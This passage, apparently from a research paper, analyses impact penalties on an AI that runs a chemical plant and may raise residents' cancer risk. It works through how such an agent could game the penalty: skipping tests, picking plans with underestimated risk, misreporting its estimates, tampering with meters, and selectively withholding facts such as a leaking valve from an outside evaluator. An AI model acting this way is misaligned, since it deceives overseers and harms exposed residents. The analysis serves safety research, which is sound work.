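A limit can also encourage testing. Suppose the AI's estimate starts at 0.026, and a test would change it to 0.09 with probability 0.2 or 0.01 with probability 0.8. The AI runs the test because its expected payoff from doing so is 8, whereas without the test it can't act and gets nothing. An agent under a limit will therefore look for evidence while its estimate is too high, and has a reason to stop once the estimate is low enough.

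The linear penalty has its own weakness if it counts reductions in risk as impact too, as Armstrong and Levinstein's R does, because it can then discourage the AI from testing. The solvent in the earlier example is equally likely to raise the risk by 0.020 or lower it by 0.010, and discharging it without a test is worth 5 to the AI. If a test showed a rise, the penalty would be 20, and if it showed a fall, the penalty would be 10. The AI would gain nothing from the discharge in either case, so it expects 0 with the test and 5 without. A penalty that credited the AI for lowering the risk would make the test worth doing, since the AI would expect 10 with it and 5 without, but it would also reward the AI for having an impact.

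An agent may deliberately skip the test to stay under the limit, which lawyers call wilful blindness when a person does it. Training could produce the same habit without that intent. With the limit in place, an agent earns 10 each time it skips the test and 9 on average when it does the test, so ordinary reinforcement would teach it to skip.

### Choosing the plan with the lowest estimate

An agent that neither tampers nor avoids evidence can still underestimate the penalty when it chooses among several plans. Suppose the AI has ten ways of disposing of the solvent, each worth 10 before the penalty, and each would raise a resident's risk by 0.012. Its estimates of that increase are correct on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.004. The true increase carries a penalty of 12, which makes every plan worth −2, so an AI that knew the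 true increase would do nothing. This AI picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which averages about 0.006, half the true figure, so the plan appears to be worth about +4.

The error grows with the number of plans the AI considers:

| Plans considered | Average of the lowest estimate | Apparent net value | True net value | Chance that at least one plan passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.012 | −2 | −2 | 31% |
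| 3 | 0.009 | +1.4 | −2 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.006 | +4.2 | −2 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.002 | +8.0 | −2 | over 99.9% |

A more capable agent that searches more widely will therefore do worse here, unless its estimates also improve.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that this happens whenever someone uses uncertain estimates to pick the best option. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worse than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average. The second row of the table shows the same case with the direction reversed, where the lowest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true shift.

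The curse weakens when the options' true values differ more, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen. In their 2007 correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler give an expected disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations when the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 when they are two apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper understated these figures as 0.22, 0.05 and 0.00 because of an error in the simulation.

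*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the version of the bias that applies to a penalty, where the decision-maker looks for the lowest number, and traces the bias to Jensen's inequality. Here the inequality implies that the average of the lowest estimate can't be higher than the lowest of the averages. For the ten plans, the average of the lowest estimate is 0.006, and the lowest of the averages is 0.012.

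An underestimate doesn't always lead to a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the error in the chosen option's estimate from regret, which is the loss from not having chosen the best option. If the AI had to use one of the ten plans, its regret would be zero, since all ten are equally risky. Its regret is 2 because it could also have done nothing, and the low estimate made acting look better. An impact penalty is meant to settle the choice between acting and doing nothing, and the curse biases that choice toward acting.

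The easiest remedy is to estimate the chosen plan's risk again with new data. The second estimate will average 0.012, because the AI didn't use it to choose the plan. If the AI goes ahead only when the second estimate also falls below 0.010, the chance that it acts drops from 98% to about 30%. But much of this protection is lost if the AI keeps moving to the next plan until one passes both times.

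Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The AI uses what it knows about plans of this kind to move each estimate towards their average, and moves it further when the errors are large compared with the real differences between plans. Here the plans don't differ, so an AI that knew this would estimate 0.012 for every plan and hold them all back. If the true shifts varied around 0.012 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the same as the errors, the AI would move an estimate of 0.006 halfway, to 0.009. The correction works only if the AI estimates the average and the spread reasonably well, and under a self-assessed penalty it supplies those estimates too.

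Neither remedy helps much when the model has the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where a model predicts the effect of a treatment that can be set anywhere from 0 to 1. The model is accurate and calibrated on historical data in which the treatment was assigned at random, and the analysts use separate data for fitting and evaluation. They then choose the setting that the model rates best, and none of the promised benefit is real. The model is accurate on average over all settings but badly wrong at the one they chose. Similarly, a toxicology model might be accurate for the solvents that plants ordinarily use but fail on the unusual mixture that an AI finds when it searches for the lowest predicted risk.

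Selection affects even an agent that has unbiased estimates, reports them honestly and wants to avoid harm. Other errors can add to its effect, such as language models' leniency towards their own actions, which Khullar and colleagues measured.

### Misreporting the risk

An agent built on a language model may have no risk estimator that its designers can read, so they might ask the agent to estimate the risk and compute the penalty from its answer. The agent then has a reason to give a low number. A proper scoring rule is a well-known way to reward honesty. It scores a forecaster based on the forecast and what later happens. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, defines a rule as proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score from any other report than from the honest one, and strictly proper if the forecaster expects a worse score from every other report.

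The Brier score, a common strictly proper rule, charges the forecaster the squared difference between the report and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the AI believes that a resident's risk is 0.022 and reports r. Its expected charge is

0.022 × (1 − r)² + 0.978 × r²

The AI's expected score is lowest, at 0.021516, when it reports its actual belief, r = 0.022. Reporting 0.012 instead raises the expected score to 0.021616, an increase of 0.0001, which is the square of the 0.010 by which the AI misstated its belief. Misstating its belief in either direction raises its expected score, so the AI will tell the truth if it cares only about the score and cares in proportion to the score's size. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) states the second condition explicitly, requiring the forecaster's utility to be linear in the score.

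The loss from lying is tiny here, because a single resident's outcome reveals little about whether her risk was 0.012 or 0.022. But under the penalty, that difference decides whether the AI may discharge the solvent. Suppose another plant already releases the same solvent upstream of a second town, and the designers score the AI's report on a resident there, so they will learn the outcome whatever the AI does. They multiply the squared error by 50,000 and also use the report to compute the penalty for the AI's own discharge. If the AI honestly reports 0.022, it has to hold its solvent back. If it reports 0.012, it can discharge the solvent and gain 8 after a penalty of 2. The lie adds 50,000 × 0.0001 = 5 to its expected Brier charge, so the AI still comes out 3 ahead.

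The AI gains by lying about this discharge until the multiplier reaches 125,000. At that level, it would lose about 120,000 if the resident fell ill, compared with the 10 that a discharge is worth. The designers could make the total less erratic by spreading the same incentive over 10,000 residents, with a multiplier of 12.5 each. Even at 125,000, the AI has a reason to understate the risk of discharges that would pass anyway. If it believes the risk is 0.015, its best report is 0.011, which lowers the penalty by 4 and raises the expected charge by 2.

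Boutilier's remedy is to cancel the forecaster's stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the weekend to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would like to exaggerate the chance of rain. The mayor pays him by a proper scoring rule, minus whatever he gains from her decision. The deduction offsets his gain from the rental, so only the scoring rule affects his report. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such a forecaster has this form.

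The mayor has to know what each decision is worth to the forecaster. Boutilier shows that if she knows each value only to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. AI designers have an advantage because they write the task score themselves, but a trained agent may also value things the score doesn't include. The remedy also removes the AI's reason to do its task. If the designers subtract the full benefit of discharging the solvent, the AI will report honestly but won't care whether the plant runs, which is acceptable in a forecaster but not in an agent whose job is to run the plant.

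If the stake remains, no finite reward for honesty removes manipulation entirely. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider a city that asks experts about the risk of an extreme storm before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. Some of the experts have ties to construction companies, and others own property that the barriers would devalue. If spending rises in proportion to the experts' average probability, then for some beliefs the reports will distort the spending by at least roughly

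(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n)

where γ is the total size of the experts' outside interests, β is the city's budget for rewarding accuracy, ℓ is how steeply spending rises with the average probability, and n is the number of experts. Wüthrich and colleagues also design a payment rule that comes close to this limit by concentrating the rewards where the decision is most sensitive to the reports. In a simulation based on data from loans in Uganda, their rule raised a lender's profits.

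According to the formula, asking more experts would help, but this depends on who they are. If the designers asked n copies of the same AI and each copy had the same stake in the discharge, γ would grow in proportion to n and cancel the benefit. The budget seems less of a constraint for an AI than for a city, because the designers can make the reward for accuracy as large a number as they like. But a large reward for accurate forecasts also gives the agent a reason to make its forecasts come true. Wüthrich and colleagues mention earlier work on this problem, with the example of an employee who predicts that a software release will be late and then sabotages it. An AI that controls what goes into a river could similarly act to make its forecasts come true.

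Usually nobody learns what would have happened under the option not taken, which is another difficulty that the example of the second town avoided. Researchers have studied this problem closely in decision markets, where people bet on the consequences of each available action and someone then uses the bets to choose one. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule fails in this setting because only the chosen action produces an outcome to score.

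This failure can occur even if the forecaster has no stake in the decision. Suppose there are two ways to clean up a spill, which fail with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, and the operator uses the one with the lower reported probability of failure. The forecaster receives a Brier penalty on its forecast for the method used. If it reports honestly, the operator picks the better method and the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it instead reports 0.95 for the better method and 0.9 for the worse, the operator picks the worse one and the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The forecaster lowers its expected penalty by steering the operator towards the method more likely to fail, because that method's result is easier to predict.

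One solution is to choose actions partly at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. But *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision-maker must then sometimes take an action with a worse forecast. The chemical plant would occasionally have to discharge a solvent that the AI had reported as dangerous, to check whether the AI was telling the truth. *Proxy Forecasting* instead asks for forecasts of something observable that stands in for the consequences. For the solvent, this could be a laboratory result, if it is a good guide to whether the solvent causes cancer in people.

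*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition between at least two forecasters, whose scores always add up to zero. The decision-maker takes the action that looks best in any of the forecasts, and in equilibrium this action is the best one. The forecasters can't all gain by steering the decision towards a predictable action, since one forecaster's gain is another's loss. But two copies of the plant's AI would both gain from the discharge itself, so competition would not remove their shared reason to understate the discharge's risk. Wüthrich and colleagues note that earlier work on decision scoring rules, which score forecasts used to make decisions, also left out forecasters with an outside interest in the decision.

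An agent can report a low risk without lying, which would mean intentionally reporting something other than what it believes. If training rewards a language model for discharges that go ahead, and they go ahead when the model gives low numbers, it may learn to give low numbers without ever forming a higher estimate to conceal.

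## Using an outside evaluator's estimate

An AI can game a penalty that it assesses itself, so the designers might have someone else estimate the risk, calculate the penalty and give the AI that number before it acts. In the solvent example, the toxicologist's estimate of 0.022 was high enough to stop the discharge. She was trying to estimate the evidential risk, which is undefined until someone specifies whose evidence counts, at what time, and how well the evaluator must reason from it.

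Each of these can change the decision. The toxicologist may reach one figure from the published literature and another after seeing the plant's maintenance records. If a study published a year after the discharge raises the figure to 0.040, the evidential risk on the day of the discharge was still 0.022, and a penalty meant to guide the choice has to use 0.022. An evaluator who misreads a dose in a rat study might arrive at 0.012 from evidence that supports 0.022.

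The philosopher Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, sets a standard for the reasoning. She defines an event's probability, given some evidence, as the degree of confidence that a conscientious reasoner with a good grasp of statistics would have in it. This reasoner spends a long time looking for data, discards what is irrelevant or unreliable, and interprets the rest correctly for the case at hand. Her definition does not specify whose evidence the reasoner starts from.

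### The evidence someone ought to have

Perry argues that scientists can't settle how large a risk is without help from ethics, at least for moral purposes. To determine what risk one person imposed on another, we have to make an assumption about what an actor in that position ought to have known and believed at the time, and we need moral considerations to choose that assumption. Perry calls the resulting standpoint a morally determined epistemic perspective. Suppose a plant manager discharges a solvent without reading its safety sheet, believing the solvent is harmless. If we think that anyone who discharges chemicals should read the safety sheet, then the risk he imposes is the one that the information in the sheet supports.

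Perry's view is awkward for impact penalties. According to Naiff and Goel, part of the appeal of these penalties is that people can agree about impact while disagreeing about value. If the size of an impact depends on what the agent ought to have known, designers have to make a value judgement. But that judgement is fairly limited, since two people who disagree about whether the plant should exist can still agree that its operator should read the safety sheet.

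The legal philosopher John Oberdiek takes this kind of perspective in *Imposing Risk* (2017), which Kenneth Simons reviewed in 2018 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Oberdiek wants an account of risk that people can act on and that can also fault them for ignoring evidence. If risk depended on the actor's own beliefs, someone who overlooked clear signs of danger would count as imposing little risk. People can't act on frequencies either, because nobody can say which reference class to use. Oberdiek therefore bases risk on the evidence of a reasonable person, who investigates with due care before acting but has limited time and ability. Rowe classes this as a subjective account because it refers to the evidence a reasonable person would use, although it doesn't require the actor to hold the resulting belief.

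Oberdiek adds a duty to describe risks in a way one could justify to others, including those who bear them. For example, proper respect for coal miners in West Virginia requires using the risk that miners face, rather than the lower risk to coal country residents in general. He concludes that "risks must be given their gravest characterization".

This duty could change the result in the solvent example. Suppose the toxicologist's figure of 0.022 is an average for the town. A tenth of the residents drink from wells beside the river and have a risk of 0.058 with the discharge, while the others have a risk of 0.018. The baseline is 0.010 for everyone. The penalty is 48 if she uses the well drinkers' risk, 12 if she uses the average, and 8 if she uses the other residents' risk. Only the penalty of 8 is low enough for the discharge to go ahead. Under Oberdiek's duty, she would use the well drinkers'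 figure.

### Objections to the reasonable person

Simons agrees that the reasonable person is a good middle ground between facts and beliefs, but he doubts that the gravest description is well defined. It could be the risk to inattentive miners, to miners who are already ill, or to miners who choose not to wear safety equipment. Oberdiek's own test, whether the description is justifiable to others, might exclude the miners who refuse the equipment, but it is harder to see how it would exclude those who are ill. In the solvent case, the evaluator could keep narrowing the group until it contained a single resident, about whom she has almost no data.

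Simons also points out that most of us both impose risks and bear them, as drivers do. If the risks are mutual and everyone benefits, always using the gravest description may forbid too much. Oberdiek replies that we should consider every activity with the same risk profile together. Amish farmers may reject modern transport, but they benefit from being allowed to do other things that are about equally risky. Simons finds the reply promising but suspects that it allows benefits to be added up across people, which Oberdiek criticizes elsewhere. The objection about mutual risks seems weaker for an AI that runs a plant, since the AI imposes a risk of cancer but can't get cancer itself, although the town may benefit from the plant.

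Another objection comes from strict liability, the legal rule that some people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. It applies to abnormally dangerous activities, among others. Simons complains that Oberdiek assumes a standard of fault without arguing for it. This objection matters less for an impact penalty, which has to influence a choice before anyone is hurt. The company that owns the plant could still be strictly liable afterwards.

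Burri's more basic worry is that the conscientious reasoner might decline to give a number at all. In her example, the owner of a Pit Bull called Faustus wants to know how risky it is to walk him. National statistics suggest about 0.00000137 accidents per hour of walking. Faustus belongs to a dangerous breed and lives in a crowded area, but he is good-natured and nearly always on a leash, and his owner is experienced. The owner could guess at the effects, multiplying by ten for the breed and two for the crowds, then dividing by five, two and two for the three factors that reduce the risk. These guesses cancel out, so the owner gets the national figure again. If the breed actually raised the risk a thousandfold, that answer would be a hundred times too low. Burri thinks that a careful reasoner who couldn't measure these effects would usually withhold judgement.

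A toxicologist could be in the same position if she had good data on the solvent but none on how it reacts with other pollutants in the river. Burri considers it too demanding to expect ordinary people to collect the missing data, even if an ideal reasoner would. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* offers a way to think about risk in terms of normalcy instead of probability, but the formula for R needs a probability.

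A fixed limit on risk requires a less exact estimate than a linear penalty does. Burri describes a dog owner, Lisa, whose circumstances all make her safer than average, so the average is an upper bound on her risk even though nobody knows the exact figure. Similarly, if every unmeasured factor would make the solvent safer, the toxicologist could say that the risk is at most 0.022. She couldn't say this if some of the factors made the solvent more dangerous.

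Burri thinks people should generally follow society's rules of due care, which regulators can base on data about an activity as a whole. But they should depart from a rule when their own case doesn't fit its purpose. For example, an inexperienced owner whose dog can overpower him may obey the leash law and still endanger others. Similarly, a chemical plant's discharge permit assumes that the plant's equipment works.

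### When the agent knows more than the evaluator

Suppose the AI proposes a smaller discharge that is still worth 10. The toxicologist assumes that the valve will close properly afterwards and estimates a probability shift of 0.006. But the AI knows that the valve leaks and that three times as much solvent will reach the river. If the rise in risk is proportional to the dose, the shift is 0.018.

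Now suppose the valve is sound and the AI proposes the original discharge, for which the toxicologist estimates a shift of 0.012. The AI knows that a new filter removes three-quarters of the solvent, so the shift is only 0.003.

| | Evaluator's shift | Net value on her figure | Shift given what the AI knows | Net value on that figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaking valve | 0.006 | +4 | 0.018 | −8 |
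| Working filter | 0.012 | −2 | 0.003 | +7 |

The penalty is too small for the leaking valve, so the AI discharges the solvent. In a town of 10,000 people, the toxicologist expects 60 additional cancers and the AI expects 180. The penalty is too large for the filter, and the plant gives up a discharge that would have been worth 7 after the correct penalty.

The first error can occur even if the AI is accurate and honest. Its objective uses the toxicologist's figure, so it can expect 180 cancers and still gain 4 from the discharge. A penalty based on its own estimate would have stopped it. For the penalty to be right, the AI would have to tell her about the leak, which would lose it the 4. Telling her about the filter would gain it 7. She is therefore likely to hear about filters but not leaks.

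The toxicologist can allow for this by assuming that the valve leaks until the AI produces a pressure test. If the valve is sound, the AI has reason to supply the test, because it values the discharge at 4. But this works only because she knows that valves can leak, and she can't ask for proof that a hazard is absent if she has never thought of it.

### A reasonable AI

The reasonable person has ordinary human abilities, so the standard needs some adjustment for an AI that knows more than any human evaluator. If the designers kept the human standard, the penalty would reflect only what a careful person would know. An AI that discovered a new hazard could then ignore it without being penalized.

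The designers could instead ask what a careful reasoner with the AI's data and abilities would conclude. Perry's wording suggests this standard, since he asks what an actor in that position ought to have known. More evidence would also count as available under it. Expecting a dog owner to run a study may be unreasonable, but an AI with access to a laboratory might do the missing test in a day. If it skipped the test, it would be responsible for what the test would have shown, just as the plant manager is responsible for what the unread safety sheet said.

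However, a human evaluator would struggle to apply this standard. The toxicologist can check whether the AI took a published study into account, but she can't easily check a conclusion that depends on millions of sensor readings and reasoning she can't follow. As the AI's knowledge grows, the standard requires more of it, and she becomes less able to tell whether the AI has met it.

The evaluator might compare the AI with its peers, which is how ordinary people seem to judge reasonableness. In four experiments, Jaeger (2021) found that laypeople's judgements consistently depended on how others behave and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. But it isn't clear who the AI's peers are. If they are human plant operators, she is back to the human standard. If they are copies of the same AI, they will share its blind spots, so even if they would all discharge the solvent, that is little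 evidence that doing so is safe.

### What behaviour reveals about the harm an agent expects

An evaluator who wants to judge an AI by what it knows has to find out what that is. She could ask it, but Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments showed that a language model's reports can differ from its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer could learn by watching what an agent does and what happens as a result.

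They separate the agent's internal model from the true domain, the part of the world where the agent acts. Both are structural causal models, sets of equations that give each variable's value from its causes, some of them hidden. Such a model also predicts what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a certain value. A belief is any probability that follows from the internal model. An agent is "grounded" in a domain if, for every action open to it, its model gives the outcomes their true probabilities in that domain. Extensive training in a domain might make an agent nearly grounded in it.

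Even a perfectly grounded agent can be unpredictable under new conditions. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In its records, the first works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the records equally well. Under one, the treatments will work for 20% and 80% of the new patients, so the AI will prefer the second. Under the other, they will work for 80% and 40%, so it will prefer the first. An observer can't tell from the records which model the AI has.

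Their main definition of harm compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, had earlier developed this approach with causal models. When there are only two outcomes, good and bad, the harm an agent expects from an action is the probability that the action leads to the bad outcome and the baseline would have led to the good one. For the solvent, it is the probability that a resident develops cancer with the discharge and would have stayed healthy without it. This can be larger than the probability shift, which subtracts any cancers that the discharge prevents.

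If an agent is grounded at the cohort's frequencies, 0.040 with the discharge and 0.010 without it, the harm it expects must lie between 0.030 and 0.040. It is 0.030 if the agent believes that the solvent never prevents a cancer, and 0.040 if it believes that the solvent prevents every cancer that would otherwise have occurred. Behaviour and outcomes can't narrow this range. (These limits follow from the definition of harm. The formula in the paper's preprint instead gives limits on the probability that the person does well either way.) An appendix defines harm as the probability that the action would produce the bad outcome in cases where the agent took the baseline action and all was well. Under that definition, too, an observer can find only a range. For a familiar domain, the theorem supports only the claim that inferring an AI's perception of harm from its behaviour is approximate, which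 is weaker than the introduction's claim that it "can provably not be inferred" from behaviour alone.

That theorem doesn't cover new settings. The theorems that do are about which actions an observer can rule out because the agent must consider them inferior. A step in their proof also limits the risk the agent expects. Suppose its records cover many towns of equal size, and the river ran low in 90% of them. In those towns, cancer rates were 0.040 with the discharge and 0.010 without it. Engineers now plan to keep the river low everywhere. For the other 10% of towns, the agent could expect anything from no cancers to cancer in every resident.

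| | Lowest risk the agent could expect | Highest risk the agent could expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the discharge | 0.036 | 0.136 |
| Without the discharge | 0.009 | 0.109 |

The probability shift the agent expects could therefore be anywhere from −0.073 to +0.127, so the observer can't tell whether the agent thinks the discharge exceeds the threshold of 0.010. To be sure it does, she would need records in which the river ran low in more than 98% of the towns.

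The range is narrower if the agent is also grounded in settings where someone deliberately changed the conditions, or if the observer knows that no hidden cause affects both the river's level and the residents' health. But if the agent learns only that the river will change, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action, however much data she has. These are worst-case results, covering every model that fits the data, including one in which everybody in some towns gets cancer. An observer who could dismiss such models as implausible would learn more.

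The theorems also depend on strong assumptions. The agent must choose whatever its model rates best, the observer must see the reward the agent is actually pursuing, and the data must be unlimited. The causal models exclude feedback loops, but a plant controller creates one when it reads a flow meter, adjusts a valve and reads the meter again. The original solvent AI also isn't grounded, because it estimated a risk of 0.012 when the frequency was 0.040.

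Bellot and colleagues show how to relax several of these assumptions, but the ranges become wider. In the medical example, a grounded AI might consider the second treatment better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4. If its probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1, these figures rise to 0.88 and 0.55. The solvent AI's error was 0.028, nearly three times the threshold on the probability shift. An observer who allowed for errors of that size couldn't tell whether the AI expected the discharge to exceed the threshold, even in a familiar setting.

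### Gaming an outside estimate

An outside estimate blocks one of the four routes to gaming fairly well. The evaluator supplies the number, so the penalty stays the same if the AI changes its own estimator. To lower the penalty by tampering, the AI would have to interfere with her software or the measurements she uses, for instance by recalibrating the flow meter.

The AI can still gain by avoiding evidence if the evaluator relies on it to run the tests. In the earlier example with a limit on the estimated risk, a toxicologist with the AI's evidence would also estimate a risk just under the limit, so if she waits for the AI to run the laboratory test, it still does better to skip it. But she gains nothing from the discharge, so she has no such reason to avoid the test. If she can order it herself, she also prevents the AI from gaining this way.

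An outside estimate can weaken selection but does not rule it out. Suppose that the toxicologist's estimates for the ten equally risky disposal plans have random errors with the same distribution as the AI's. If the AI picks a plan by its own estimates and her errors are unrelated to them, the plan has a 31% chance of passing, the same as one picked at random. If the AI can see her estimate for every plan before it chooses, the chance that at least one passes is 98%, the same as with its own estimates. If it can only partly predict her errors, with a correlation of 0.5, the plan it picks has about a 60% chance of passing. An automated evaluator, such as the overseers in Overman and Bayati's penalty, can score far more plans than a toxicologist could, but an AI that can consult it freely can also search for plans whose risk it underestimates.

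The AI also gains nothing directly by reporting a false probability, because the formula no longer uses its figure. It can still mislead, without lying, an evaluator who relies on it for facts about the plant. It can give her accurate flow meter readings from the discharge and leave out those from the following night, when the valve was leaking. She could catch the leak with her own meter if she installed it downstream of the valve and kept it running.

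## Using true frequencies or an ideal observer

The toxicologist misjudged the leaking valve because nobody had told her about it, and an AI that knows about every valve may know little about cancer. Designers might therefore prefer a probability that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. In the solvent example, this is the cancer frequency of 0.040 among exposed residents, and using it would stop the discharge. The figure comes decades too late to guide the AI, but it could still be the standard for other estimates, though only if it is a single number.

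### The reference class problem

Rowe illustrates frequency with a fair coin. The proportion of tails approaches 0.5 as the number of tosses approaches infinity, so a single toss has a 0.5 probability of landing tails. But a town has a limited number of residents, who differ in ways that affect their health, so the frequency depends on whom we count.

Suppose a fifth of the town's 10,000 residents smoke and a tenth drink from one well beside the river, with smokers no more likely than anyone else to use the well. The frequencies of cancer might then be:

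| Reference class | Without discharge | With discharge | Probability shift | Penalty | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All residents | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 30 | −20 |
| Smokers | 0.030 | 0.114 | 0.084 | 84 | −74 |
| People on the well | 0.010 | 0.166 | 0.156 | 156 | −146 |
| Smokers on the well | 0.030 | 0.330 | 0.300 | 300 | −290 |
| Nonsmokers off the well | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 5 | +5 |

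All of these are true frequencies. A smoker who drinks from the well belongs to the first four classes, so the shift in her risk could be any of four numbers. For a nonsmoker who doesn't use the well, the discharge fails if we count her among all residents but passes if we count her among people like herself.

The philosopher Alan Hájek states the problem in general terms: we can classify a single event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Limiting the class to people who are relevantly similar to the resident doesn't help much, because a trait is relevant if it affects her risk, and both smoking and the well affect it.

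Designers can avoid part of the problem by penalizing the average shift across the town. This average is 0.030 however they group the residents, because the discharge causes 300 additional cancers in total. But the discharge also belongs to many classes. Suppose the frequency of cancer is 0.019 across all towns downstream of similar discharges, but 0.040 across those on slow rivers like this one. The first figure gives a net value of +1, so the AI would go ahead. The town may also have unusually good water treatment, and there may be no other towns with both a slow river and good treatment from which to calculate a frequency.

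Hájek argues that most other informative interpretations of probability have their own version of the reference class problem. Jonathan Fuller proposed interpreting medical probabilities for individual patients as degrees of belief, to avoid some of these difficulties. Devanesan (2023) argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that Fuller misidentifies the issue and so doesn't solve it. A toxicologist who bases her degree of belief on frequencies still has to decide which group's frequencies to use.

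A natural remedy is to keep dividing the class until no further trait changes the frequency of cancer. After smoking and the well, we could divide the residents by age, genes, and how much water each one drinks. If earlier causes determine everything that happens, some further difference always separates the people who will develop cancer from those who won't, so we would stop only when everyone in a class develops cancer or nobody does. The frequency in every class would then be 1 or 0.

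### Whether a risk is itself a harm

The same difficulty appears in a philosophical debate about whether exposing someone to a risk harms her even if she never falls ill. The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that it does, provided that the risk is objective. She claims that "agents have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks" (quoted in Rowe), and that imposing such a risk damages this interest. In the solvent example, 9,600 of the 10,000 residents stay free of cancer, but on her view the discharge still makes them worse off if they didn't want the risk. A penalty on the probability shift would then measure a harm that exists as soon as the AI opens the valve, whereas if she is wrong, it would measure only a prediction of harm.

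Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, objects that people usually want to avoid a risk only because they want to avoid the harm. Someone who wants snow only so that he can ski gains nothing from a snowfall if he never goes skiing. Similarly, a resident who dislikes the risk only because she doesn't want cancer loses nothing if she stays healthy. Bowen allows that some people may want to avoid risk for its own sake, but then risk would harm only those people, which he finds counterintuitive. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the desire-based account, including against the objection that no such harm exists.

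If risk is a harm, designers also have to avoid counting it twice. With μ = 1,000, they might impose a penalty of 30 for the probability shift and then, on average, another 30 for the extra cancers. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, addresses this by treating the harm of the risk as part of the final harm if that harm occurs. The risk then counts separately only for people who stay healthy.

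Rowe argues that no kind of risk is itself a harm. Like the others in this debate, he takes a harm to be a setback to someone's legitimate interests. In his case Russian Roulette Aggressor, Beth's revolver holds a blank, so the subjective risk of one in six exists only as her degree of belief. Her belief can't set back Adam's interests, so the risk doesn't harm him. Stefánsson suggests a possible exception to the premise that one person's beliefs can't set back another's interests, since Adam might have a legitimate interest in Beth loving him. But Adam's interest in staying alive isn't an interest in what she thinks, so the premise seems right in this case.

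Finkelstein can accept this conclusion, because she claims only that objective risk is harmful. Rowe therefore adds a second case, Deadly Bingo. Beth has a lottery machine with twenty balls, connected to a gun that points at Adam and fires if ball 13 comes up. Adam knows nothing about it. Rowe asks when the risk, if it harms Adam, begins to harm him. The only candidate is the moment when Beth presses the start button, because setting up the machine creates no risk until it runs, and the result is no longer uncertain once the ball comes out.

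Rowe then imagines a perfect predictor who knows all the earlier causes and foresees that ball 13 will not come up. A rational guardian of Adam's interests who heard this prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk. But if the risk were a harm, the guardian would have a reason to pay something. Rowe concludes that the risk itself doesn't harm Adam. Someone might reply that the risk is harmful from the perspective of people who can't predict the draw, but Rowe answers that this makes it subjective again.

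Placani defends a narrower claim, that some risks are harmful because of what the person imposing them intends. Her account of risk starts from frequencies, but a community's values help determine which increases are large enough to matter. Placani argues that someone who exposes another person to such a risk without her consent, in order to harm her, sets back her interest in dignity by treating her as a target. Rowe replies that Beth insults Adam's dignity just as much if the gun holds a blank, so her wrongful act matters rather than the objective risk.

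This reply is strong because Placani limits her argument to cases where the action actually increases the likelihood of harm. Yet she also thinks the victim's dignity suffers even if someone knows that the bullet will miss. Her account applies less clearly to the solvent AI, which wants the 10 units of task value and has no wish to hurt anyone. Placani allows that reckless or negligent risks can also damage dignity, but she doesn't try to say which ones do.

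### The ideal reasoner

Stefánsson concedes that Rowe's arguments work against frequencies in a deterministic world, where earlier causes fix everything that happens. So he relies instead on the ideal reasoner's degree of belief, an account of objective probability he takes from the philosopher Richard Bradley.

Nobody has to hold this degree of belief, because the facts determine what it would be. Stefánsson compares it to temperature, which can make a run unsafe for someone whether or not she knows how hot it is. A high risk of a heart attack can likewise set back her interest in safety without her knowledge. In Deadly Bingo, he thinks Beth begins to harm Adam when she presses the button, as long as pressing it makes the objective probability that Adam will be shot greater than zero.

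The perfect predictor doesn't refute this view, but answering Rowe requires conceding that, if a perfect prediction is possible, the best possible judgement must agree with it. When the predictor is certain that ball 13 will not come up, the objective probability that it will is therefore zero, and Adam faces no objective risk. The guardian refuses to pay because there is no risk to remove, so the case can't show that objective risks are harmless.

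But the concession creates a problem for Stefánsson's thesis, which is about objective risks that don't result in harm. If perfect prediction is always possible, any harm that doesn't happen had an objective probability of zero, so there are no such risks. He maintains that these risks can themselves be harmful whether or not the world is deterministic. In a deterministic world, that requires a limit on what even the best possible reasoner can know.

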